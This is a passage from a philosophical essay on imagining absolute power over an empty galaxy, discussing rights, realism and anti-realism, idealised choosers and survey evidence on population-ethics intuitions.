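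Imagine a walled town where people's average happiness is 100 if you lock the gates and 95 if you leave them open, because some people storm out after quarrels and regret it. A hedonist would lock the gates. If you would leave them open, you may think that freedom is worth at least five units of happiness per person, or that you have no right to lock anyone in, however good it would be for them.

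Nozick's later work fits the second explanation better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he divided ethics into layers and held that a society may enforce only the first, the ethics of respect, which consists of rights against interference. On this reading, the framework limits what a maker may impose on people but doesn't imply that all stable worlds are equally good. You could think the monks were wasting their lives and still believe you had no right to close the monastery.

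### Other people's galaxies

Giving the chooser an empty galaxy avoids the problem of what to do about existing people who disagree with her. Some of them might want the galaxy for themselves, and others might want everyone to leave the stars alone. In 2026 several writers argued about whether people should be able to own galaxies, which is a practical version of this problem.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, governments delay creating superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people own claims to resources in space and can sell them, so some buy up others' galaxies, and those who were already rich end up with far more than the rest.

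Simon Lermen had already argued in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that nothing like this will happen. He thinks property rights always depend on power, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to respect ours. Even one that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth it found. One commenter replied that an AI might follow its company's instructions, in which case money, property and other institutions could survive. *Dos Capital* also doubts that anyone would respect private property on the scale of galaxies.

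We can set aside these disagreements about what will happen by supposing that people will respect any division we choose, and ask which division would be fair. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and there are eight billion people, an equal division gives each person two and a half galaxies. One critic of the AI 2040 epilogue objects to letting people sell their shares, because someone with a thousand galaxies has roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and so could live about a thousand times as long. The critic would ban sales, just as we don't let people sell themselves into slavery, and would leave the more distant regions for later generations to allocate. A reader pointed out that people might then copy themselves to claim more.

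Once other people have shares, you can get more of what you value by trading with them. A hedonist doesn't care where her hedonium is, so she would swap a galaxy close to home for two remote ones. Her neighbour, who wants to live near his friends, might accept. Both would gain without agreeing about the ultimate good.

If you would give up half of your own galaxy to make life happier in someone else's, even though you would never see it or meet anyone in it, you care about more than having a domain to arrange as you please.

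Most people also wouldn't accept that an owner may do whatever he likes. If he plans to fill his galaxy with tortured minds, his neighbours shouldn't have to bribe him to stop, any more than they should have to bribe him not to torture his dog. One participant in the debate suggested inspections that could prove a galaxy contained no such suffering without revealing anything else about it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses superintelligent surveillance as a way to prevent what it calls galactic anarchy. The word "nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. However, inspectors powerful enough to stop any owner could also dominate all of them.

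### Choosing a world and ruling one

The best defence against the domination objection is that people can use the absolute-power thought experiment to work out what is good without concluding that anyone may seize power. A doctor can believe that her patient would be better off if he stopped drinking without believing that she may lock him in his house. Only a consequentialist can infer "I may create it" directly from "this world is best", and many who use the thought experiment aren't consequentialists. Bartle says his book is about the responsibilities of gods and isn't a power fantasy, and someone imagining a galaxy can likewise focus on a creator's responsibilities.

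This defence rebuts the charge that the exercise justifies tyranny. But it addresses only whether a maker may dominate, and domination might also make a world worse.

We can test whether unused power over people matters by comparing two galaxies whose people live exactly the same lives. In the first, the maker keeps her controls and could rewrite someone's mind or end the world at any moment, but never does. In the second, she destroyed the controls on the first day. Nobody in either galaxy knows she exists. A hedonist would say the galaxies are equally good. If you think the second is better, you believe it is bad for people to be at someone's mercy, even if she never touches them and they never find out. On that view, a chooser who thought of the inhabitants only as material would miss part of what makes a world good.

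Destroying the controls would leave nobody able to rescue Tomas. A maker who valued both Tomas's independence and his welfare might instead keep the controls but alter them to work only when an inhabitant asked for help, and only on that person's own life.

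## Whether the answer reveals the good or only the chooser's wishes

Suppose Nadia has an empty galaxy and decides to fill it with small towns. She has thought about it for months and feels sure. Her choice could be evidence of at least four things:

- that a galaxy of small towns really is better than the alternatives, whatever anyone thinks of it
- that she now wants such a galaxy
- that she would want it if she knew more and had thought about it for longer
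- nothing lasting, because next month she would choose something else

The last possibility is the easiest to check, by asking her again in a month and again in a year. If she picks towns, then hedonium, then scholars, her choices probably reflect her moods. But if she gives the same answer for forty years, we still don't know which of the other possibilities is right, since people can hold a prejudice that long.

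### What realists and anti-realists can each learn

A moral realist believes that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them. For a realist, Nadia's choice is a kind of testimony. She imagined several worlds and reports that one seemed best, and we have to decide how far to trust her. Moore, a realist, thought we know the basic truths about goodness without inferring them from anything else. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that any way we have of recognising a true proposition can lead us to accept a false one. A realist should therefore want testimony from other people too. If people from many cultures independently chose small towns, that would be better evidence than Nadia's certainty, though they might all share a bias.

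An anti-realist thinks there are no such facts, so she sees the exercise as closer to self-examination. It can still go wrong, since Nadia may believe she wants towns for the sake of friendship when she really wants them because her grandmother lived in one. But once Nadia knows all the relevant facts and her wishes are consistent, the anti-realist thinks there is nothing left for Nadia to be wrong about.

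An anti-realist might say that "good" means "what I would choose if I had absolute power". Moore's *open-question argument* is aimed at definitions of this kind. If the definition were correct, "I would choose the towns, but are they good?" would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, yet it seems to be a sensible question. Critics reply that two different ideas can pick out the same thing. People had the idea of water long before chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and perhaps we could similarly discover that being good is the same as being what we would choose. Moore's defenders answer that the idea of water left something for chemists to discover, because water is whatever explains how the stuff in rivers and lakes behaves. The idea of goodness doesn't seem to leave anything similar to discover. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

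Moore also argued from disagreement. Suppose Omar would fill the galaxy with hedonium. If Nadia is only reporting that she approves of towns, and Omar is only reporting that he approves of hedonium, both reports can be true and they have nothing to argue about. Yet they would think they disagreed. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson later gave anti-realists a better account, on which Nadia and Omar express their attitudes instead of reporting them. Attitudes can conflict even if none of them is true, and if there is only one galaxy, Nadia and Omar can't both get what they want. Moore at first conceded that this view had as good a claim to be true as his own. Soon afterwards he returned to realism and said he couldn't imagine what had induced him to think of abandoning it.

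In the interview *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), Philippa Foot says the news of the Nazi concentration camps convinced her that views like Stevenson's had to be wrong. If moral judgements only expressed attitudes, she thought, there would be no substance in telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong". A maker who fills his galaxy with slaves because he enjoys giving orders raises the same problem. An anti-realist can hate what he does, and can stop him if she is strong enough. But if he knows all the facts and still likes his galaxy, she can't say that he has missed anything. This is hard to accept, but it isn't much of an argument for realism, because there may be nothing he has missed, even if we would like there to be.

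Foot also argued that we can't call just anything good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her example of a man who thinks it is a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, and who praises other people for doing it. She thought we can't understand this as a moral judgement unless something connects the practice to human good or harm. On her view, if someone filled a galaxy with hand-claspers and called it the best of all worlds, we could ask what was good about it and, if there was no answer, ignore the choice rather than treat it as a discovery about value.

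Requiring a connection to *human* good seems too strict, since a galaxy of alien artists could surely be good. If we require only a connection to the good of some creature, we can allow the aliens and still exclude the hand-claspers. But this also excludes Moore's beautiful world, where nobody exists to enjoy the mountains, so anyone who would create that world has a reason to resist Foot's rule.

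### Can a world be good?

Some philosophers think that realists and anti-realists both start from a mistake, because it makes no sense to ask which world is best. Peter Geach's argument in *Good and Evil* (1956) begins with the grammar of "good". A red car is red and is a car, so you could find out that a distant object is a red car by seeing that it is red and hearing from a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes that it is a car. You couldn't find out that it is a good car by combining two reports in this way, because "good" is more like "big". A big flea isn't a big animal, so we have to know what kind of thing we are talking about before we can say whether it is big.

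Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so, and that words like "thing" and "event" are too empty to set a standard. On his view, it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. We can say that it was bad for Caesar as a living organism but good for him as someone who hoped people would worship him as a god, and we can ask whether the murderers acted well or badly.

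A world seems at least as hard to judge as an event, so we can extend his argument:

1. To call something good is always to call it a good thing of some kind.
2. This makes sense only if the kind comes with a standard, as "knife" and "car" do.
3. "World" doesn't come with a standard.
4. So it makes no sense to call a world good, or to ask which world is best.

The third premise is plausible. Unlike knives, worlds have no purpose that we know of. If God made the world to combine variety with simple laws, as Leibniz thought, we could call it a good world if it did this well, but we would still want to know whether this purpose was good.

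The first premise is weaker. Someone can think a nuclear missile is a bad thing while admitting it is an excellent missile. Geach could answer that she means it is bad for the people it would kill, and he might be right about her. But facts about how we usually use "good" can't prove that nobody could use it differently. If the ordinary word won't do, Moore can invent another one for what he means.

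An invented word would not satisfy Geach, who complained that philosophers who call pleasure good in a special, indefinable sense expect us to assume that the sense exists. The complaint against Moore is fair, but it shows only that he hasn't explained what he means. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism*, which discusses a similar argument, concludes that the meanings of words neither rule out pure goodness nor guarantee it. It adds that a largely parallel argument would count against categorical imperatives, which are requirements that bind us whatever our purposes are.

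Judith Jarvis Thomson (1994) makes a similar argument in *Goodness and Utilitarianism*. She holds that all goodness is goodness in some way, and that this is damaging for consequentialism, which needs goodness on its own to exist. Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on goodness*, gives the examples of being good at football and at baking.

The hedonist who controlled a galaxy with one inhabited planet had separate opinions about which world she would like to look at, which she would like to live in, which she had a right to make, and which was best. Thomson can make sense of the first three, since a galaxy can be good to look at or good to live in, and rights don't depend on the goodness of worlds. Thomson would reject only the opinion about which world was best, which the absolute-power thought experiment is supposed to help us form.

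### Ranking worlds

The natural reply is that we do rank worlds, and seem to understand one another when we do. Nearly everyone would say a galaxy of happy towns is better than one of torture chambers.

The example of the flea supports this reply. We need a noun to say that something is big, but not to say that it is *bigger* than something else. We can say that a small elephant is bigger than a big flea without classing them together, because both have a size. So perhaps one world can be better than another even if no world is simply good. But this is true only if "better" has a single scale, as "bigger" does, which Thomson denies. If worlds can be better only in particular ways, asking which of two worlds is better is like asking which of two suitcases is "more" without saying whether you mean heavier or wider.

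Comparing the happy towns with the torture chambers doesn't settle the matter, because the towns are better in practically every way, both to live in and to look at. Everyone could agree on that without having a single scale of value. A more informative comparison is between worlds that are better in different ways, such as a beautiful galaxy and an uglier one whose people are slightly happier. If you can say how much extra happiness would make up for the ugliness, and your answers to similar questions are consistent, you are using an overall standard. But it may only be a standard of what you like, so a realist still has to argue that it is a standard of what is good.

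The philosopher Richard Kraut takes a less extreme position. According to *Against Absolute Goodness*, Arpaly's (2013) review of his book of the same name, Kraut thinks it makes sense to call something "good, period", but that nothing is. He compares absolute goodness to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He thinks it is enough that things can be good for someone or good of their kind.

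Surprisingly, Kraut tries to keep Moore's verdict that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either. He compares this to calling one box larger than another, which doesn't imply that the first has more of a property called largeness. Arpaly finds the comparison confusing. If a world can be better without being better for anyone or better of its kind, Kraut's view is much less provocative than it first seems. She prefers another of his suggestions, that one state of affairs is better than another if we have overwhelming reasons to bring it about instead.

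This suggestion would save the thought experiment, since even someone who thinks no world is good can ask which world she has most reason to make. But some reasons to make a world have nothing to do with what it is like. If your sister has paid you to build her a galaxy of windmills, the payment gives you a reason to build it but doesn't make the galaxy any better. We would have to ignore reasons like promises and debts, and count only those that come from the world itself. Sometimes the two kinds are hard to tell apart. If you are reluctant to create a world that contains a victim, your reason may be that the world would have a victim in it, or that you would be the one who put them there.

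Foot, too, gave "a good state of affairs" a meaning, but she thought the phrase had no sense outside benevolence. Voorhoeve says Foot wanted to return it to its everyday use, in describing the kinds of things that a benevolent person should want. For example, a benevolent person wants other people to have enough to eat, and can call it a good state of affairs when they do.

Benevolence isn't the only virtue. In one of Foot's cases, you are driving along a beach to save five people from the tide, and can reach them only by running over and killing someone else. She thinks you must not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that a man whose charity is limited only by his justice is "not less than perfect in charity". If she is right, refusing to run him over isn't choosing a worse state of affairs out of respect for justice, because there is no neutral standpoint from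 which to call it worse. Similarly, she would reject the claim that a maker sometimes has no right to create the best world, because a just and benevolent maker doesn't have a ranking of worlds that justice then forbids her to follow.

Foot's view is attractive when there are people to be benevolent towards, but it is less clear what a benevolent person should want for a galaxy with nobody in it.

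### Good for people who don't exist yet

Kraut's main argument against absolute goodness is what he calls the problem of double value. Some pleasures are good for the people who feel them, and that is already a good reason to pursue them. Kraut thinks we add nothing by saying that these pleasures are also good, period. This is convincing for people who already exist. If Tomas, the slave in the silver mine, has a broken leg, his maker needs no reason to help except that the broken leg is bad for him.

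If you leave a galaxy empty, nobody misses out on the happiness you could have created there, even though that happiness would have been good for whoever had it. So if the only reason to make something is that it is good for someone, it isn't obvious that you have any reason to fill the galaxy. People who think a galaxy of happy towns would be better than a galaxy of gravel seem to need the absolute goodness that Kraut rejects.

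Kraut also objects on moral grounds. He imagines a mother who teaches her talented son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, period, and never asks whether it will be good for him. He finds her chilly. Arpaly doubts that the mother's belief in absolute goodness is to blame, because we expect a mother in particular to be devoted to her child's good. If the same woman sat at her desk proving theorems for their own sake, she would not seem so chilly. *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* also argues that caring about absolute value need not make a person's motives impersonal.

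Someone who makes a galaxy has to think like both of these women. Before she creates anyone, she has nobody in particular to love, so we can hardly blame her for asking which world would be best. Once the inhabitants exist, she would be cold if she still thought of them only as contributions to a good world.

What is good and what is good for someone may also conflict. In *The Value Gap*, Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that they conflict so sharply that we have to choose which to put first, with no obvious grounds for the choice. Gregory (2024) has doubts about this thesis in a review of the book. If the thesis is right, a maker who could improve her galaxy by making its people slightly worse off might find no good reason to decide either way.

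In *Genethics*, the philosopher David Heyd makes the more radical claim that we can't judge the creation of the first people by the good of people, because there are none yet. If he is right, a maker starting with an empty galaxy has only her own good to go by, and her choice can reveal only what suits her. This would be awkward, since the galaxy was supposed to be empty to remove distractions from the question of what is good.

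But suppose the maker has to press one of two buttons. One creates a galaxy of tortured minds and the other a galaxy of happy ones, and she will die as soon as she presses either, so the result can't affect her. Surely it matters which she presses. Someone who agrees with Heyd could say that once the tortured minds exist, their lives will be bad for them. But if she creates the happy minds instead, their lives will be good for them. If we can count the badness before anyone exists, we need a reason not to count the goodness. People with a suffering-focused view may be content to count only the badness. Everyone else has to count both or accept that it makes no difference which button she presses.

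### What an empty galaxy hides

Starting with an empty galaxy has another disadvantage. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that valuable things that already exist deserve keeping, even when we could replace them with something better. An empty galaxy contains nothing to keep, so starting with one can't show people whether they agree with him.

Suppose you can create one of two planets, each with forests and canyons but no animals or people. One is slightly more beautiful, so you create that one. Now suppose the less beautiful planet already exists and is a billion years old. You could turn it into the more beautiful one instantly and without effort. If you would leave it alone, you agree with Cohen, even though you would not have chosen to create that planet.

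We can't explain this by giving each planet a fixed value. Suppose the plainer planet is worth 100 and the more beautiful one 110. If you would keep the plainer planet, you might add 20 to its value because it already exists, making it worth 120. But if the more beautiful planet had existed first, the same reasoning would have added the 20 to that one instead, so your preference depends on which planet you start with.

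You could avoid this by ranking whole histories instead of planets. A history in which someone destroys an ancient planet and replaces it might then be worse than one in which the ancient planet survives. This is a reasonable way to include Cohen's point in a ranking of worlds. But a chooser who starts with an empty galaxy still won't notice his point, because nothing is destroyed in either of the histories she compares.

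The point matters more with absolute power, because a maker who replaced her planets whenever she could improve them by one per cent might replace them every morning, so that nothing she made would grow old.

Some people would keep the plainer planet only because they are used to it. To rule this out, we can suppose that nobody has ever seen it or ever will. You can also ask how much better the replacement would have to be for you to accept it. If you would accept one that was twice as beautiful, existing things have some extra value for you, but not very much. The thought experiment is therefore worth doing twice, once with an empty galaxy and once with a galaxy that already contains something good.

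### Asking a better-informed version of yourself

Many anti-realists think there are no facts about value apart from what people want, but still want to say that we can be wrong about what is good for us. They usually appeal to an *idealised chooser*, the person one would be with full information and unlimited careful reflection. Sidgwick's definition of the desirable, which assumes a perfect forecast, is an early example.

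In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, the idealised chooser acts as an adviser. You ask what your fully informed self would want you to want in your actual situation, not what that self would want for itself. The difference matters when choosing a world, because a Nadia who knew everything might find small-town conversation unbearable but could still recommend such towns because they would suit the people who lived in them.

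Connie Rosati objects that no single viewpoint can take in all the lives to be compared. If Nadia's adviser lives the life of a sceptic who doubts everything, and then that of a monk who has never doubted his faith, she will remember her doubts and won't know what it is like never to have had any. If she forgets the sceptic's life first, she will have nothing to compare the monk's life with. Hedonium is harder still, because a mind with no memories or thoughts can't report afterwards what its experience was like. The order in which she lives the lives might also affect her verdict. Just ten lives can be lived in more than three million orders, and it isn't clear why any of them should be the right one.

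We don't always need to live a life to judge it. I know it is better to be a monk than to be tortured every day, though I haven't experienced either. But we wanted an adviser for harder comparisons, such as between hedonium and a life of friendship and discovery, and Rosati's objection is most serious there.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) raises a more general problem, which he illustrates by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world filled with complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. They are computing something that galaxy Joe can't explain. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no". Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe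 warns that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe after going through the process that produced him. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being successfully brainwashed. So to decide whether he should believe galaxy Joe, we have to say which processes improve a person's judgement and which corrupt it. Carlsmith finds problems with three ways to do this.

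- We could choose a process without consulting the person's own attitudes, for example by giving them all the facts. But the facts don't tell anyone how to settle a conflict between two things they value for their own sake.
- We could let the person decide how they want to reflect. But people are often torn about this too, and some would choose a process that left them permanently deceived.
- We could use the process that the person would choose if they were idealised. But this is circular, and an effective brainwashing could easily leave someone convinced that brainwashing was the right process.

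One of his examples, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is especially relevant to hedonism. Suppose people who spend time in bliss-inducing machines regularly come to think that such bliss is the highest good, and you would too. Your idealised self may become a hedonist if she uses the machine, but may go on believing in friendship and knowledge if she doesn't. So we can't use her to find out whether hedonism is true until we have decided whether using the machine would teach her something or merely addict her.

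It would help if every reasonable process of idealisation led to the same values. Carlsmith thinks they might at least lead to some of the same values. He doubts, for instance, that any plausible idealised version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks. This is enough to rule out some worlds, though it may not help us choose between the good ones.

One reader of the essay pointed out that only people who have no firm values yet can act as if the processes agree without risking a loss. If the processes do agree, these people gain by following one, and if they don't, no result is better than another, so nothing is lost. But if Nadia already cares deeply about her towns, and reflection turned her into an admirer of patterns of light, she would have lost something by her present standards. Hanson's advice to think carefully before using unlimited power is therefore better for someone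 who is unsure of their values than for someone who isn't.

Anti-realists also face the question of why idealised choosers should have any authority. If a thing is good for me only because I care about it, why should it matter what a much cleverer person who developed from me would care about? In the abstract of a talk at the University of Michigan, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles can be. For someone choosing a world, it matters whether she treats her idealised self as a judge, whose verdict would settle what is good for her however strange it was, or as an adviser, who can point out what she has missed but leaves the choice to her.

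Carlsmith prefers something like the second arrangement. He thinks you can't spend your whole life trying to match the person you would become. At some point you have to choose, and you partly create yourself by choosing. This adds a possibility to Nadia's list. She may have had no settled wish until she chose, and her choice may reveal neither a fact about value nor a wish she already had.

If nothing she could have chosen would have been a mistake, it is hard to see why she needed all those months of careful thought. Carlsmith expects that such choices can be different from arbitrarily picking one of two identical bales of hay, but he admits he hasn't worked out how.

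### Does the scenario add anything?

In one online version of the thought experiment, you and an advanced, well-supplied spaceship have just come into existence through an enormous fluke. You are alone on board, and you can clone yourself, start a new society on some planet, or blow up the ship and leave the universe without intelligent life. The experiment's author hoped people would find out what they valued about their existence.

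One reader offered some tentative answers but found the exercise surprisingly difficult. They kept thinking about how improbable the situation was, and then had to remind themselves that this wasn't the point. It seemed to them that they would have to work out directly what they valued and then apply the answer to the spaceship. If so, why bother with the spaceship? We can put the objection like this:

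1. You can choose a world only if you already know what you value.
2. If you already know what you value, you don't need to choose a world to find out.
3. So choosing a world can't tell you what you value.

The first premise is false for most people. It would be true of Clippy, an imaginary robot in Carlsmith's essay whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot for its goals, so that anyone could learn what Clippy valued by reading the slot. People have no such slot, and can often tell which of two things they prefer before they can say why. Similarly, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and linguists use such judgements to work out the rule.

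This shows that we *could* learn something from the scenario. Its defenders usually say that it forces us to set priorities and shows us which things we value only as means.

Imagining absolute power can reveal a person's priorities, but so can more ordinary choices. Suppose a woman says she values knowledge and happiness equally, then gives nine tenths of her imagined galaxy to minds that are happy but know very little. She has learned that she doesn't value them equally, or at least that she needs to explain what she meant. But she learned this only because her galaxy was finite, and deciding how to divide a charitable donation would also have forced her to choose. Imagining the galaxy does remove some reasons that could confuse the choice, such as that people study better when they are happy.

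The claim about means is more convincing. If someone had asked the young Yudkowsky whether he valued intelligence, he would sincerely have said yes. He questioned this only when he imagined infinite computing power, so the scenario gave him a better answer than asking himself directly what he valued would have. The scenario can also help people who already have a theory. One of Carlsmith's examples is Cindy, who tries to raise average happiness but would change her mind if she learned more about what her theory implies. She could learn this by comparing one supremely happy mind with a crowded galaxy.

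But a scenario can also add things that have nothing to do with the chooser's values, as the spaceship does. Another reader said they would meditate and read Buddhist teachings, because Buddhism is well suited to a solitary life. We learn from this how that reader would cope with being alone, but very little about what kind of world they think is best. The complaint about redundancy is more justified for the spaceship than for the galaxy, where the chooser doesn't have to live in the world she makes and can put as many people in it as she likes.

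You can check whether the complaint is true of you by writing two lists of what you value for its own sake, in order of importance. You write and seal the first before you imagine having a galaxy, and write the second after choosing your worlds. If the lists are the same, you learned nothing from the scenario that you couldn't have worked out without it. If they differ, perhaps you had mistaken a means for an end, as Yudkowsky did, in which case the second list is better whether or not realism is true. If you can't find any reason for the change, the second list may be no better than the first, and you may only have been carried away by the story.

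## How far judgements about imagined worlds can be trusted

A person can misjudge an imagined world even when she isn't absorbed in a story. To choose well between two galaxies, she has to grasp how many minds each contains, picture lives that nobody has ever lived, and notice when she prefers something only because she is used to it. Psychologists have studied how well people do some of these things, but their subjects judged birds and small civilisations, not galaxies, so the results are only indirect evidence about the absolute-power thought experiment.

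### Numbers too large to picture

In 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migratory waterfowl from accidental death. Different questionnaires mentioned 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that people offered roughly the same amount whatever the number. This is *scope neglect*, the failure of judgements to change in proportion to the numbers. Someone choosing between worlds with 10<sup>36</sup> and 10<sup>39</sup> minds may likewise barely respond to the difference.

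The survey tried to measure something close to intrinsic value. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, a review of such surveys, explains that they estimate the value people place on things just because they exist. Critics object to the method, and there are good reasons to be careful with this result. Someone who gives a fixed sum to every good cause will offer the same sum for any number of birds. Also, people who saw only one number had no other to compare it with, so they never said that 200,000 deaths are no worse than 2,000.

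Someone choosing between galaxies can look at both numbers together, which should help, but she may still focus on the wrong one. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although the second option saves more. The preference weakened when they thought about the choice.

A defender of the total view can use scope neglect to explain why the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant. Nobody can picture the difference between a billion people and a trillion, since both look like a crowd that reaches the horizon. When someone judges that a trillion drab lives are worse than a billion rich ones, she may be comparing two crowds of the same size, one happier than the other. This is a fair reason to distrust her judgement, but it doesn't support the total view, because she can't picture a trillion rich lives either. It also doesn't apply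 to someone who thinks even one more drab life adds nothing to a world of rich ones, since she can picture one life.

To test how size affects people's choices between populations, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans which of two civilisations they would prefer to come into existence. One was ten times the size of the other, and the people in both were either all equally happy or all equally unhappy. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

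| Sizes compared | Happy civilisations | Unhappy civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants objected more strongly to extra unhappy people as the numbers grew, and by the last row they slightly preferred the *smaller* happy civilisation. If they had simply stopped noticing large numbers, both columns would have moved towards 4 instead. Several participants wrote that they were worried about crowding, although they had accepted that neither civilisation would have any problem with overpopulation and that both had several Earth-like planets to live on.

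In another experiment, 213 people compared 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness, +100, with larger populations at +50. Among those told to think hard, the average rating was 3.28 when the larger population had 100,000 people and 3.55 when it had a billion, with 7 meaning that the larger population was definitely better. Multiplying the population by 10,000 hardly changed the average rating. This may be scope neglect, but we would also expect it from people who think that no number of lives at +50 is as good as a thousand at +100. We could find out which it is by asking the same people about one life at +100 and ten at +50, which they can easily imagine.

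In a third experiment, fewer than half of the participants recognised that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40 have the same total happiness. Participants preferred the smaller, happier population even when they had calculated the totals correctly, so the preference wasn't just due to arithmetic errors.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Caviola and colleagues also asked 474 participants how much happiness a world would need for it to be better that it existed. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest as if someone were torturing them, and said what percentage of the people would have to be happy. The other group said what percentage of each person's life would have to be happy. The average answer to both questions was about 75 per cent.

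This may only mean that torture is more intense than falling in love. So the researchers gave 356 new participants a scale on which −100 is the worst suffering imaginable, +100 is the greatest bliss, and ±1 is barely different from feeling nothing. They varied whether the happy people in the imagined world were extremely or mildly happy, and whether the unhappy people were extremely or mildly unhappy.

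We can work out from the answers how much weight participants gave to suffering. Suppose 62 per cent of people are at +100 and 38 per cent are at −1. For every hundred people, there are 6,200 units of happiness and 38 of suffering. If participants judge that these just balance, they are counting a unit of suffering about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness. The last column of the table gives this weight for each version.

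| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Implied weight of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | about 160 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | about 0.05 |

Nobody could consistently hold all four weights. The last one implies that a unit of suffering matters much less than a unit of happiness. Different people answered each version, and some may have taken "mildly" to mean more than 1. But even if they took it to mean 20, the last two weights would still differ, at about 8 and 0.9. The most likely explanation is that many participants wanted a comfortable majority of people to be happy and paid little attention to how happy or unhappy anyone was.

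To rule out differences in intensity, the researchers told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equal in strength, and that the people in the imagined world agreed. The average requirement fell to about 61 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent. Most participants wanted a larger margin, but more than a third said 50 or 51, weighing happiness and suffering equally.

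The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of published research, asked two experts to evaluate these experiments. Stijn Bruers suspected that the wording of the question had influenced the answers. He suggested also asking what percentage would have to be happy or unhappy for the world to be *negative* overall. If people said that 61 per cent would have to be unhappy, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike, and would only want a clear margin before calling a world good or bad. According to a summary by Reinstein, the other expert, who was anonymous, complained that an average of many different moral views may not be anybody's view, so we can't take it as what "people believe".

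Other results fit Bruers's suspicion. Caviola and colleagues asked 369 people how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one person, who was either as happy or as unhappy as possible. On their scale, 4 meant no change. When the world started out empty, the average rating was 5.64 for the happy person and 2.38 for the unhappy one, almost equally far from 4. When the world already had ten billion neutral people, both ratings were closer to 4, but still about equally far from it.

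This experiment comes closest to the choice facing someone with an empty galaxy. Its participants thought it good to create a happy person whom nobody needed, which people with strongly suffering-focused views deny. The result isn't conclusive, because someone could give two ratings equally far from 4 and still never accept one maximally unhappy person for the sake of one maximally happy one. Bruers expected people's answers to depend on their other options and had only weak confidence in the finding.

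Participants in the experiment could also answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2 per cent did. This suggests that philosophers aren't the only people who rank worlds. It wouldn't persuade Geach's followers that the question has a clear meaning, because people can feel they understand a question that has none.

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry found in the first experiments to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and the world's total well-being comes out negative. If Bruers is right about the wording, this conclusion could depend on whether researchers asked when a world becomes good or when it becomes bad.

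We also have to separate how people weigh suffering from how much of it they expect. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* uses one ratio for how much good is needed to make up for something bad, and another for how much bad the future will contain relative to the good. Someone might oppose settling the galaxy only because she expects wars. If she imagines having absolute power, she can decide that there will be no wars. If she would still leave the galaxy empty, her expectations can't be the reason.

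### Contradictory answers

In an experiment that bears directly on the Mere Addition Paradox, Caviola and colleagues asked 237 people whether it would be better to have 1,000 people at +100, or the same people plus another 1,000 at +50 who lived too far away ever to meet them. Parfit's argument begins from the claim that adding such people doesn't make a world worse. Participants told to follow their first reaction tended to think it did, with an average rating of 3.11, where 4 meant the two civilisations were equally good. Those told to think hard averaged 3.86, close to indifference.

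So the first step towards the drab galaxy is less obvious to most people than to many philosophers, though it seems more acceptable on reflection. People who reject it may prefer a higher average. But the same preference led other participants to a conclusion that is very hard to accept. Another 245 people judged a civilisation where everyone was at −100. They tended to think it would be better to add 1,000 people at −90, because this improves the average, even though the added lives would be close to the worst suffering imaginable.

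When the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good or bad to create people whose lives aren't worth living but who are less miserable than everyone else, participants said it was bad. Thirty-five per cent of those asked about unhappy populations said this even though they had earlier favoured adding such people in the examples. Those two answers can't both be right, so a person choosing a galaxy should write down a general principle as well as her choices between particular worlds, and look for conflicts between them without assuming that either the principle or the choices must be correct.

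Instructions to reflect made people focus more on totals, but the change was small, and a minute's thought in an online survey is very different from the unlimited reflection of an idealised chooser. The participants were Americans who were paid 35 to 45 cents each. In the experiment with the population of a billion, about a quarter of recruits failed a question about how someone at level 0 feels, although they had just read that the answer was neither good nor bad. The researchers left them out of the main analysis. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none, so nobody knows whether people in other countries would give similar answers.

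### Why good worlds sound bad

To judge a world, people have to imagine what it would be like, and most have only a brief description to work from. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky argues that nearly any detailed description of an excellent world will sound unattractive.

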